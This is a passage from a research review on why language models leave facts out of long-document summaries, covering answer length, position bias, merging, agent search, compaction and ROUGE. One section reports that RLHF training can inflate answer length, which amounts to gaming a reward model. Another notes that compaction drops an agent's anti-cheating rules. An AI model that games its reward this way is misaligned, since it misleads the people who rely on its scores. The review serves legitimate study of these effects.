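| Human experts | – | – | – | – | 470 | 1,339 |

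Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest F1, but GPT-5 and Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash have higher recall, meaning they left out fewer of the facts the experts had included. They rank lower because they also included more facts that the experts had not. A lawyer worried about missing something would therefore choose one of them over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For 10 of the 12 models, precision is higher than recall by about 10 points or more. Dou and colleagues conclude that models omit key information more often than they invent it. The recall scores show that the models left out a great deal, but precision against an expert's summary doesn't measure faithfulness, so how much they invented is unknown.

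#### Longer files

Every model's recall was 12 to 26 points lower on the longest files than on the shortest. Precision mostly held steady or rose. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, precision rose from 63.4% to 68.1%, while recall fell from 63.6% to 47.9%.

Cutting files to fit the context window explains only part of this. The two Claude models had 200,000-token windows, so they received at most two fifths of the longest files. GPT-4.1 received those files whole and still had slightly lower recall than either.

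The experts also wrote much more about long cases. Their summaries grew from 470 words for the shortest files to 1,126 for files of about 256,000 tokens and 1,339 for the longest, an average of about 1,200 for the two largest sizes. The commercial models other than GPT-5 mostly wrote 500 to 800 words for those files. The definitions of precision and recall imply

recall = precision × (facts in the answer ÷ facts in the reference)

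For Gemini 2.5 Pro, recall divided by precision is about 1.0 on the shortest files and 0.7 on the longest. This means its summaries stated about as many checklist facts as the experts' did for the shortest files, but only about 70% as many for the longest. Even if all of those facts had matched the reference, recall on the longest files could not have passed 70%. (The ratio is approximate because the published figures are averages and the scorer gives half credit for partial matches.) Recall is therefore lower on long files mostly because the model stated fewer facts than the expert. The ratio isn't enough to tell whether the model failed to use the other facts or judged them unimportant.

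Summary length was a weak guide to quality in this study. Its correlation with the overall score was 0.31 across all summaries, largely because the weaker open models also wrote less. Among the commercial models it was −0.11. Including facts that the expert left out lowers the overall score, so a longer summary could have omitted less and still scored no higher.

#### Settlements and other rare items

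Models reliably included facts that have a single value and recur throughout a file. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries scored 0.97 for matching the expert's on the filing date, 0.83 on whether the case was a class action, and 0.80 on the judge's name. Models did worse on items with several values. The five best models scored 0.4 to 0.5 on court rulings and on the facts behind the lawsuit, which a model has to collect from many documents before deciding which to include.

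The models did worst on related cases, settlements and the monitoring of court orders, scoring below 0.2. On three settlement items, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00. These scores rest on few examples, because many of the lawsuits were still in progress and settlement terms came up in only 8 of the 100 cases. The failure is still serious for a legal summary, because a settlement may be how the case ended. It is also hard to excuse as compression, because the prompt had defined the settlement items.

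Settlements are easy to miss because they come up rarely within a file, whereas the parties' names appear on almost every page, and because they usually stand near the end of a document. Models normally pick up details at the end of the input well, but when a prompt contains several documents, the end of one can fall in the middle of the input. For models with small context windows, cutting the text to fit also removed the end of each document, where a settlement would be. Gemini 2.5 Pro received every file whole, so cutting can't explain why it missed settlements.

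GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 included many details beyond the checklist. More than 90% of their summaries had more than eight such facts, while the other models averaged fewer than four per case. But few of these extra facts were the ones the experts had chosen. The two models scored only 17.3 and 16.7 out of 100 for overlap with the experts' own extras, the best scores of the 12 models. A summary can therefore include many details and still omit the ones a particular expert would want.

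#### Reading in small pieces

Dou and colleagues also had small open models work through each file in pieces of 16,000 tokens and fill in the checklist as they went. Recall was 28.2 points (60%) higher than in the summaries of the five best commercial models, which implies a rise from about 47% to 75%. The gain was largest for related cases (45.9 points) and settlements (36.6) and smallest for basic information such as the parties and the filing date (13.9), most of which the summaries already included.

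The missing facts were in the files, and weaker models could find many of them when given less text at a time. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shorter inputs. A checklist has no length limit, so the method also recovers facts that a model had found but left out to keep its summary short.

The method's higher recall came with many more wrong or unwanted entries. Once a wrong value entered the checklist, it tended to stay there, and the models often filled in items that the expert had left empty. The best checklist produced this way had an F1 of 38.8, compared with 46.9 for GPT-4.1, which received the whole file and looked for one item at a time.

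### Omission at a fixed length

In the lawsuit study, models may have omitted facts because they wrote less than the experts. Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, made this less likely by telling each model how many words the human summary had. They tested eight open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 1,049 Canadian court opinions. Annotators had marked the sentences in each opinion that state the legal issues, the conclusions and the reasons for them. These sentences make up only 7.7% of the opinions but 66.5% of the human summaries, so there is little doubt about what a summary should contain.

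The scorer breaks each important argument into small facts and labels every fact as covered, missing or misstated. If an argument consists of four facts and the summary covers three, that argument scores 0.75. The summary's score is the average over all arguments. The best models scored about 0.72, and the human summaries scored 0.98.

The opinions averaged only about 4,400 words and easily fit in the window, yet the models omitted 28% to 47% of the important facts, depending on the model, and misstated 3% to 6%. The method somewhat exaggerates the gap between omissions and misstatements because it checks only a list of important facts and does not count invented claims about anything else.

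Coverage was lower when the important arguments came later in the opinion. The correlations between the arguments' average position and coverage ranged from −0.14 to −0.21, so position accounts for less than 5% of the variation in coverage. The models took most of their content from the start and end of the opinion, while the human summaries showed no preference for particular positions.

Models also covered conclusions better than issues or reasons. This was still true when Elaraby and Litman compared arguments of similar length, and when they looked only at opinions whose arguments were mostly at the start or the end. Readers of these summaries would usually learn who won but less often why, although a lawyer looking for a precedent needs the reasons most.

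The same models did much better on 40 scientific articles about computer graphics. The best scored about 0.80, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 for the human summaries. Even a good summary can leave out relevant facts. The human writers omitted almost a fifth of the facts tested, which came from sentences that annotators had rated very relevant to a summary.

### Newer models

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human writers with the newest models tested in these studies: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. None of the studies tested Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear how much the latest models leave out.

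The comparison used five collections, including Chinese web novels, European legislation, and scientific papers paired with news articles about them. Three human annotators rated each of 1,820 sets of summaries without being told which summaries were by humans. The human summaries won between 66% and 90% of the head-to-head comparisons. They scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher for coherence. The human summaries were shorter relative to their sources than the models' were, so brevity does not explain the models' lower informativeness.

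To find out whether the length of the source mattered, the researchers divided the scientific papers into three equal groups by length. The table shows the average human score minus the average model score, with model judges apparently supplying the ratings:

| | Shortest third | Middle third | Longest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
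| Coherence | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Conciseness | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

Humans' lead over the models in informativeness was three times as large for the longest papers as for the shortest. This is consistent with the drop in recall on long court files, which was found in models about a year newer. However, it is weaker evidence of omission, because an informativeness rating is an overall impression, not a count of missing facts.

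Part of the human lead may also come from information that was never in the papers. The human summaries in this collection are news articles for a general audience, and their writers often explain the background. Using the paper alone, the researchers found support for 69% of the statements in the human articles and 74% of those in the models' summaries. The human score recovered once they also accepted evidence from the web, so much of the added material was accurate. A judge could reasonably rate such an article as more informative even if the model's summary covered the paper just as well.

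## Answer length and its part in the loss of detail

A 500-word summary can omit a settlement described in the input because the model did not use that passage or because it filled the summary with other facts. A longer summary would help only in the second case.

### The length budget

The length ratio compares an answer's length with that of the reference:

length ratio = words in the answer ÷ words in the reference

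In the invented example, the Short answer has a ratio of 150 ÷ 300 = 0.5 and the Long answer a ratio of 2.

A 500-word answer that spends 30 words on each fact can hold about 17 facts, however long the source is. If the task calls for 40 facts, the answer can cover at most about 42% of them, and if it calls for 100, at most 17%, even if the model uses every passage perfectly. When the answer and the reference spend the same number of words on each fact, the highest possible recall is the answer's length divided by the reference's, up to a maximum of 1. The Short answer could therefore have reached a recall of 0.5 and got 0.4, so five of its six omissions were unavoidable at that length. The Long answer had room for all ten reference facts but left out two.

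An answer's length only loosely limits how many facts it can state, because the number of words per fact varies. In the study by Dou and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of the longest court files were only 42% as long as the experts' but stated about 70% as many checklist facts. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models to summarise the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and measured how much of the answers to a set of typical questions each summary contained. On abstracts of clinical trials, longer summaries contained more. At the 200-word target, GPT-4o's summaries contained 81% of the needed claims and Llama 3.1's contained 71%, although they were similar in length. The abstracts averaged only 290 words, so even GPT-4o's summaries, about two thirds as long as their sources,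 left out about a fifth of this content.

Sometimes length alone removes a fact that a model has already found. In an example from *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), GPT-6 Luna kept a running summary of its sessions with a user and rewrote it each time. One line recorded the user's favourite skincare brand. In session 8 the line was at word 136 of 340, and by session 30 it was at word 1,164 of 1,255. The next five rewrites all exceeded the word budget, so the software cut between 159 and 630 words from the end of each, and the line was lost.

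### What sets the length of an answer

Most models could not write long answers in 2024. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for articles of up to 30,000 words, and the longest answers had about 2,000. The team suspected that this limit came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from example prompts and answers. To test this, they trained a model with 9 billion parameters three times, on examples with answers of at most 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. The resulting models' longest answers had about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively.

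The 2,000-word limit removed only 0.1% of the examples, so the original data contained almost no answers longer than that. Adding 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words let the model write more than 10,000 words. The old ceiling therefore came from training, not from the model's design. It was slow to disappear, as most models in *WritingBench* (2025) still stopped at around 3,000 tokens. That is enough for a 1,300-word legal summary, but the experiment shows how closely the length of a model's answers follows the lengths it trained on.

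A later stage of training can make answers longer. Developers collect pairs of answers, record which one people prefer, and train a reward model to predict that preference. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Singhal, Xu and colleagues studied this process in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), using a small Llama model and three collections of questions. The reward model's scores correlated with answer length at 0.55 to 0.72. On one collection, answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens during training. Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained on that collection, compared with 27% and 53% on the other two.

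The team also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ target length − 1|

The reward is highest when the answer has exactly the target length. Models trained on this reward beat the original model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three collections, while those trained with the real reward model won 58%, 58% and 63%. Language models judged the comparisons, and they may themselves favour long answers. Developers have had three years to correct the problem, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

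The prompt matters too. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, with different word limits. Five of the models wrote these average numbers of words:

| Model | Limit of 50 | Limit of 200 | Limit of 1,000 | No limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 190 | 881 | 422 |
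| Kimi K3 | 48 | 190 | 732 | 441 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 146 | 612 | 393 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 185 | 504 | 268 |
| Grok 4 | 36 | 107 | 280 | 181 |

All eight models stayed below every limit, as instructed. Mentioning 1,000 words made them write 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as they did without a length instruction (last two columns), so a user can lengthen an answer, though often by less than the number suggests.

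### Keeping to a requested length

An instruction to write exactly 1,000 words is a stricter test. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, gave 26 models targets from 16 to 8,192 words and measured how far they missed:

length deviation = (words written − words requested) ÷ words requested

Each answer's score out of 100 depends on its deviation, which is the difference between its length and the target length, divided by the target length. An answer that is too short has a negative deviation and scores 100 × e^(5 × deviation), while one that is too long scores 100 × e^(−2 × deviation). An answer 20% short therefore scores 37, and one 20% over scores 67. When the instruction named an exact length, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with 75.4. For targets of 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored above 40.

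Summarisation gave the lowest scores for 19 of the 26 models. Part of the reason may be that some prompts oddly asked for an 8,192-word summary of a text of 10,000 to 15,000 words. But source length also seems to matter by itself. In a separate LIFEBench test, the models continued the same texts cut to different lengths, and 21 models kept to the requested length less well as the input grew.

Models seem to miss their length targets partly because they estimate their own output length poorly. In LIFEBench, when models were told to state their word counts, typical models wrote too much for short targets but underreported their word counts, and wrote too little for long targets but overreported them. One small model reported the requested number regardless of how much it had written. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) reports that the errors in three other small models' length estimates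 grew as their output got longer, and that the Qwen models with better estimates also controlled their length better.

Newer models still miss requested lengths. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compares aesthetic critiques by seven models with human ones, which averaged 54 words. When the prompt gave no length, the models averaged 240 to 397 words. When asked for 50 to 150 words, they complied 80.1% of the time with one prompt and 63.3% with another, and all the other critiques were too long. Narrower ranges brought them closer to human length, so the models can be brief when the requested range is narrow enough.

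### Too wordy on short questions, too brief on long sources

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured wordiness where a short answer is enough. Their test, YapBench, has 304 prompts of three kinds: unclear messages such as "help", simple factual questions, and requests for a single line of code. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest sufficient answer, such as "Jupiter" for the question of which planet is the largest. They scored each response by the number of characters beyond that answer, took the median for each kind of prompt, and averaged the three medians.

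Across 76 models, the result ranged from about 23 excess characters for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 1,427 for GLM-4.5, with GPT-5.2 at 87 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 97. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but release date explained only about 4% of the variation (correlation 0.21). The measure is strict, since even a polite full sentence counts as excess, and it does not test whether answers are correct.

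Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 540 excess characters in this test, yet it wrote less than half as many words as the experts about the longest court files. Both results make sense if a model's answer length varies less than the length the task needs. If a model always wrote 400 words, its answer would be about 7 times as long as a 54-word critique but only 0.3 times as long as a 1,339-word legal summary. Real models do adjust their length, but when the court files became 16 times longer, the experts' summaries grew 2.8-fold and Gemini's only 1.4-fold. The training evidence is consistent with this explanation, since a reward for length can stretch a 100-token answer without teaching a model to write 1,300 words. The explanation is still an inference, because nobody has traced both the excess and the shortfall to the same training data.

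Answers about long sources are not always short by human standards. *Segment-level Tree Search for Long Meeting Document Summarization* (2026) reports that a model's summaries of transcripts over 10,000 tokens fell below 1% of the source's length, and that a model judge rated their content less relevant as the transcripts got longer. The human-written reference summaries in that collection averaged 0.62% of the transcript's length. A summary of 0.9% would be about 1.5 times as long as a typical reference, so its weakness would have to come from its content.

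### Whether short answers cause omission

The case for blaming length rests on four premises:

1. An answer of a given length can state only a limited number of facts.
2. On long sources, the task calls for more facts than fit into the length that models usually write.
3. The model found the missing facts and could have stated them.
4. Given more words, the model would spend them on those facts.

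The first premise follows from arithmetic, but only roughly, because some models write more concisely than others. The second holds for the longest court files but not in general. In summaries of the Canadian court opinions, models omitted many important facts even when they wrote as much as the human summarizers.

The third premise is the least certain. Small models recovered many of the missing legal facts by working through the files in pieces, but that doesn't show that the larger models had found those facts when they wrote from the whole file.

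The best evidence for the fourth comes from a task with no source text, so a failure to find a passage can't be the cause. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan counted how many of the main arguments on each topic, usually about nine, a response asserted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 31.0% of them in responses of up to 100 words and 57.4% in responses of 700 to 1,000. Kimi K3 went from 32.8% to 48.9%. Longer responses covered more arguments, but coverage grew more slowly than length, and much of the added space went to developing points already made. The prompts didn't ask for every argument, so a model told to be complete might cover more in the same space.

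The near-zero correlation between length and recall that Deng and colleagues found may not contradict the fourth premise, because pooling several models can hide an effect of length. Suppose one model recalls 40% of the facts in 100 words and 50% in 200, while a weaker, wordier model recalls 30% in 200 words and 40% in 300. Each model gains 10 percentage points from 100 more words, but the correlation across the four answers is zero. The result does show that when models choose their own lengths, the length of an answer does not indicate how complete it is.

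### An experiment to separate the causes

Many comparisons of summarising models vary both the model and the length of its summaries. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026), models shorten a text to a quarter of its tokens, and another model answers questions from the shortened version. On questions the summarisers had not seen, accuracy was 3.3 points higher with summaries by GPT-6.1 Sol than with those by Qwen3.8-Flash. But GPT-6.1 Sol also used more of its token allowance, and the software cut off 74.3% of its summaries at the limit. Either better selection of details or longer summaries could explain the gain.

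A cleaner experiment would keep the model and the source fixed. The experimenter has the model write a summary, checks it against a reference and lists the missing facts. In a fresh session, the experimenter asks about each missing fact directly, with questions such as "Did the parties settle, and on what terms?" Some questions should concern things that never happened, to catch guessing. The experimenter then asks for a longer summary without naming the missing facts, and counts its words, since the model may not write as much as requested.

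| | Longer summary includes the fact | Longer summary still omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers the direct question | Too little room | The model can find the fact but doesn't select it |
| Model fails the direct question | Unstable use of the source | The model doesn't find the fact |

The experiment also needs a second summary of the original length as a control, because a model's choice of content varies from run to run and a missing fact may turn up in the repeat. Suppose that 100 facts are missing and the model can supply 70 of them when asked directly. A longer summary includes 35, and a repeat at the original length includes 10. The length limit then accounts for about 25 omissions, and failure to find the fact for about 30. The model left out the other 45 for other reasons, although it could supply them when asked. The figure of 30 is probably too low, because a direct question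 shows the model what to look for, so it may answer correctly about a fact it missed while summarising.

Parts of this design already exist. *LongSumEval* (2026) describes a method that lists the questions a summary leaves unanswered and has the model revise it. Because the revision prompt names the gaps, an improvement can't show that extra room alone would have been enough. *LCFO* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) gives each document three reference summaries, at 20%, 10% and 5% of the source's length, and about 15 questions linked to them. These would show which facts belong in a summary of each length. The documents average only 5,000 words, so testing the effect of a long input would require similar references for much longer texts.

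## What recovers lost detail

When a remedy works, it is evidence of what caused the loss. If a model starts using a passage after it is moved to the end of the prompt, the passage's old position was part of the problem. If a model misses a settlement in a court file but finds it when the file is split into pieces, the file's length was probably part of the problem. The inference is weaker when a remedy changes several things at once, as most do.

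### Moving the needed passage

The simplest remedy is to put the key passage first or last, but this requires knowing which passage that is. Attention sorting, a method from 2023, uses the model's own attention to identify it. The model processes the prompt and generates one token. The software adds up the attention weights from this token to each document, sorts the documents so that those with the most attention come last, and runs the prompt again. It can repeat this cycle several times.

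Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tested the method on two small models based on Llama 2. Each of 600 questions came with about 28,000 tokens of documents, one of which held the answer. The table shows the percentage answered correctly:

| Model | Random order | One sort | One sort with correction | Five sorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
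| LLaMA-2-7B-32K | 72.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K | 35.8 | 47.2 | 55.8 | 70.7 |

Only the order of the documents changed, so the gains are clear evidence that a document's position affects the answer. Using five sorts takes longer because the model must process the whole prompt and write an answer five times.

The "correction" column shows a test of one explanation for why a single sort isn't enough. Attention scores favour some positions, so a needed document in a bad position may score too low to move to the end. The study estimated how much attention an irrelevant document gets at each position and subtracted that amount from the scores before sorting. This changed nothing on the first model, because a single sort already put the needed document almost last. On the second, it closed only 37% of the gap between one sort and five. The settings were also chosen on the same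 questions used for the reported results, so the real gain is probably smaller. Repeated sorting must also help in some other way, but the experiment doesn't show how. An automated research system designed, ran and wrote up the study, with light human review, and it covers only one benchmark.

Reordering helps less with real search results, because convincing wrong passages move to the favoured positions too, as Cuconasu and colleagues found.

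### Correcting attention inside the model

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, left the text alone and changed the attention weights. They assumed that two things add up to the attention a document receives:

attention to a document = its relevance + the bias of its position

The method measures the bias by putting a dummy document in each position and recording how much attention it gets. Subtracting this from the real document's attention leaves the real document's relevance, plus a constant that is the same at every position. Suppose that the 10th document gets a weight of 0.030 where a dummy gets 0.010, and the first gets 0.050 where a dummy gets 0.045. The raw weights favour the first document, but the corrected values favour the 10th, at 0.020 against 0.005. The method then rescales the weights inside the model so that each document's share of attention follows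 its corrected value.

When the document needed to answer a question was in the middle of 20, ranking the documents by a 7-billion-parameter model's raw attention placed it in the top three only 21% of the time, compared with 15% for random guessing. Ranking them by corrected attention did so 68% of the time. Across two models and two sets of questions, the correction raised accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points when the needed document was in the middle of the prompt.

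Hsieh and colleagues changed the attention and accuracy rose, so biased attention caused at least part of these models' weaker performance on the middle of a text. This is better evidence on the cause than the influence curves of the structural account, because nobody had measured how those curves relate to accuracy. Hsieh and colleagues don't claim to know where the bias comes from. Their result is also compatible with the failure of Tang and colleagues' correction, which adjusted only the scores used for sorting and left the model's bias in place when it wrote the answer.

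The method needs roughly one extra pass through the model for every position, and access to the attention weights, which users of commercial models don't have. Hsieh and colleagues also warn that the bias may be useful in some tasks. A summariser of annual reports might do worse if it stopped favouring the opening overview.

### Training on shuffled documents

If models learn to favour certain positions in a text, different training should change that. Wright, Mujahid and colleagues (2025) tested this on five open models in *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization*. The models had to answer a question about a long text and quote the passages that support the answer. Without training on this task, they took too few quotations from the middle, although the relevant material was spread evenly in three of the four test collections.

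The team had a language model write 2,352 documents in separate sections, with questions, answers and supporting passages. It trained two versions of each model on them, one with the sections in their natural order and one with the sections shuffled. Training in the natural order made the models quote more but hardly reduced the position bias. Shuffling could reduce it, most clearly in the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Since the two versions differed only in the order of the sections, the result supports the explanation that the bias comes from training.

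Shuffling also made the quotations worse. Llama 3.1 8B copied 44% of its quotations exactly before training, 78% after training in the natural order and 55% after shuffled training. Its quotations were also a poorer fit for the sentences they supported after shuffled training, but on three of the four collections Mixtral's were a better fit. The summaries were about equally good either way. For a lawyer who wants to check each statement against the file, exact quotations may be more useful than evenly spread ones.

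### Summarising in parts and merging

Other remedies give the model less text at a time. In hierarchical merging, software splits a document into chunks and the model summarises each one. The software then joins neighbouring summaries until they reach a set length, the model summarises the joined text, and the process repeats until one summary is left.

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested merging on 151 American court cases, averaging 156,000 tokens, and 194 books, averaging 133,000. They split each text into chunks of 8,000 tokens, summarized the chunks and merged the summaries. They compared this with a single-pass summary, for which the text was cut to fit the 128,000-token window of Llama 3.1 70B. Merging raised the F1 of facts against expert summaries from 41.5 to 48.2 on the court cases and from 35.2 to 42.2 on the books.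 Merging recovers content, but some of it was probably in the part of the text that was cut from the single pass.

Merging can also add errors. Ou and Lapata checked the statements in summaries of one novel by hand and found that 27.3% contradicted the book with merging, compared with 20.0% for the single pass. The counts are small (27.3% fits 6 statements out of 22), so the difference could be chance, but there is a clear way for merging to cause errors. One partial summary of a court file might record that the judge granted the defendant's motion, and another that the defendant moved to dismiss the case. The model may then conclude that the judge dismissed the case, when the judge had only granted a motion for more time. The source is no longer in the prompt, so the model can't check the merged summary against it, and it takes the mistake as fact in the next round.

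Each added round of summarizing can lose more facts and introduce more errors. A file of 156,000 tokens makes about 20 chunks. If each summary has 1,000 tokens and eight fit into one merging prompt, 20 summaries become three and then one, so every fact passes through three rounds of writing. If each round made 3% of the correct statements wrong, about 9% would be wrong at the end. If each round kept 80% of the important facts, only 51% would survive. The chunk summaries may contain a lot of detail that the final summary has no room for.

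Ou and Lapata's best remedy was to give the model sentences from the source alongside the partial summaries. F1 rose further, to 49.7 on the court cases and 45.6 on the books, and in the novel they checked, contradictions fell to 18.2%. Adding the source sentences makes the prompt longer at every merge. Merging only source sentences, without the partial summaries, gave an F1 of just 23.5 on the books. A passage from a novel can take a hundred words to describe one event, so fewer events fit in the same space.

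#### An earlier test with shorter texts

Merging did worse on shorter inputs in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024). The team first measured how faithfulness varied with position. An automatic checker scored each summary sentence against every source document, and the team kept only the highest score, so that ignoring a document would not count as unfaithfulness. In four collections with five documents or sections each, summary sentences about the middle ones were usually less faithful than those about the first or last.

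The team tested several remedies with GPT-4o. Adding "focus on the documents in the middle" to the prompt helped on two of the five collections. On another, the instruction to focus on the top documents produced the most faithful sentences about the middle documents, so the prompts didn't simply direct the model to the documents they named. Merging, a running summary, and combining summaries of the documents in every possible order all did worse than the plain prompt on every collection.

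The longest of these inputs averaged about 7,600 words, which GPT-4o could easily take in whole. Merging therefore had little lost content to recover, but it could still introduce errors. Wan and colleagues measured faithfulness, while Ou and Lapata's F1 also rewards coverage, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

With a running summary, the model summarises the first document, then rewrites the summary after each new one. GPT-4o tended either to keep its existing summary, which favoured the first document, or to concentrate on the latest document. The middle documents again lost detail, even though each prompt contained at most one document and a short summary. Short prompts therefore don't prevent a position effect if the model must repeatedly choose what to keep.

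### Searching the text with tools

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It issues a command, software runs it, and the result joins the prompt for the next step. An agent can leave a long document in a file and read only the parts it needs. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a question about consumer-law infringements came with four documents totalling 404,000 characters. The agent searched for phrases such as "infringement notices", then opened 28 lines of one report.

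The team compared this method, with the prompt limited to 16,000 tokens, with pasting in the documents. The percentages for five of the seven long-input tests were:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.5, pasted text | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.6 Sol, pasted text | GPT-5.6 Sol, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 (mixed documents) | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG (reports, legal cases, papers) | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
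| AA-LCR (sets of real documents) | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| BABILong (facts hidden in books) | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |
| RULER (mostly artificial searches) | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |

Belcak and colleagues conclude that long contexts are unnecessary. The scores support this for questions like these, since searching was never more than 0.4 points worse. The scores are weaker evidence that long prompts caused the errors, because the RULER texts had 256,000 or 500,000 tokens and Opus 4.5, which has a window of 200,000, can't have received them whole.

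The agents also wrote much more on LOONG, where Opus 4.5 averaged roughly 200 tokens of output per question with the pasted text and 4,200 with search. On LongBench v2 it wrote about the same amount either way, and searching gave no gain there. Some of the improvement may therefore come from working in steps, which in earlier experiments also made accuracy depend less on where a detail appeared in the text.

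### Compaction

An agent that works for hours fills its context window with its own commands and their results. Compaction replaces this history with a summary. In the usual version, according to *Slipstream* (2026), the agent pauses while a model writes the summary, then continues from it. Some systems wait until the window is nearly full, and others compact at fixed intervals. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that waiting leaves stale material in the prompt for many steps, and that compacting at fixed intervals can erase information while the agent is in the middle of a subtask.

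Belcak and colleagues compacted conversations early and often. At the tightest common setting, the model wrote a recap once a conversation passed 12,000 tokens, including exact values, file locations, failed attempts and next steps. A new conversation then began with the original task and the recap. They found that the best recaps select what the remaining work needs rather than trying to capture the gist of the history.

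On six kinds of long task, accuracy stayed between 3.7 points below and 5.6 points above the result with the full history, across both models and all settings. Even compacting after every action lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by only 2.0 points on a set of software repairs and 3.3 points on command-line tasks. Weaker models lost more accuracy. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6% on the software repairs at the 16,000-token limit, mostly because its wordy output left little room for work between compactions.

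Many of these tasks were too short to test compaction well. With the full history, the median software repair used 32,000 tokens with Opus 4.5 and 18,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a typical run never compacted at the loosest limit and compacted once at each of the next two. FRAMES is the most relevant test for lost detail, since its questions combine facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. Compaction lowered both models' accuracy on it at every limit, by 1.3 to 3.7 points.

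The savings are also partly hypothetical. Belcak and colleagues estimate that long tasks would cost 2.2 to 8.8 times less if prices reflected the lower cost of serving short contexts. At list prices, the 16,000-token limit cut the cost of the software repairs from $420 to $313 with Opus 4.5 but raised it from $168 to $203 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Scores can also stay stable when a summary leaves out details. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compares five compaction methods on three long benchmarks. For the two models with million-token windows, the point at which compaction began had no measurable effect on performance. But on one benchmark, the first summary dropped an average of about a third of the task's rules against cheating, and later summaries dropped more. An agent can finish a task without those rules, so losing them does not necessarily lower its score.

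### Summaries as a substitute for the source

*Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) tested summaries on legal work, where scores depend on small facts. Its benchmark has 1,251 assignments, typically with seven source documents and 57 criteria. GPT-5.4-mini, working as an agent, met fewer criteria as the documents got longer. Geng and Liu then gave it a stored summary of each document. The average change was close to zero and slightly negative. If the agent had only lacked an overview, the summaries should have helped more as the documents got longer, but they did not.

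The worst losses came in tasks that depend on individual rows of facts, such as extracting or comparing entries. If a spreadsheet lists 40 payments and its summary gives their total and the months they cover, nobody can tell from the summary which payment was late. The agent could still open the originals, but it worked from the summaries instead of using them to find the documents it needed.

Geng and Liu had more success with required procedures, such as checking every number and date against the sources before finishing. With these, GPT-5.4-mini met 82.0% of the criteria instead of 68.2%, and failures from missing facts fell from 7.2% of all criteria to 4.7%. The gain may be smaller on new work, because the system contains 1,251 written procedures, as many as there are assignments in the test, although the team barred case facts and answers from the procedures.

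This study and the one by Belcak and colleagues conflict less than they seem. A recap written during a task can keep the exact values the task needs, while a model writing a summary beforehand has to guess which values to keep. In the long-input tests, the median run compacted at most once, so those results come mainly from searching the original text. Belcak and colleagues also accept that compaction loses information, and propose keeping the full history in a file the agent can search.

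Searching has its own weakness, because an agent finds only what it looks for. A question about a settlement gives the agent a word to search for, but a request to summarise the case does not. None of the 13 benchmarks that Belcak and colleagues used requires a complete summary. The small models in the lawsuit study may have recovered so many facts when they read in pieces partly because the checklist named each item to look for.

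## How answer length sways word-overlap scores

A word-overlap score compares an answer with a reference answer by counting the words they share. It takes almost no time to calculate and needs no human or model judge, so developers can use it to check every small change to a system. But the score also depends on the answer's length, so an answer that covers 40% of the reference can get the same score as one that covers 80%.

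### ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore

ROUGE is a family of scores for summaries that Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with a human-written one, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall, precision and F1 work as they do for facts, with words in place of facts. If the answer has m words, the reference has n words and they share c words, then

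recall = c ÷ n

precision = c ÷ m

F1 = 2c ÷ (m + n)

ROUGE counts a word as shared only as many times as it appears in the reference, so an answer gains nothing by repeating "settlement" more often than the reference does. The name stands for "Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation", and for about a decade researchers mostly reported recall.

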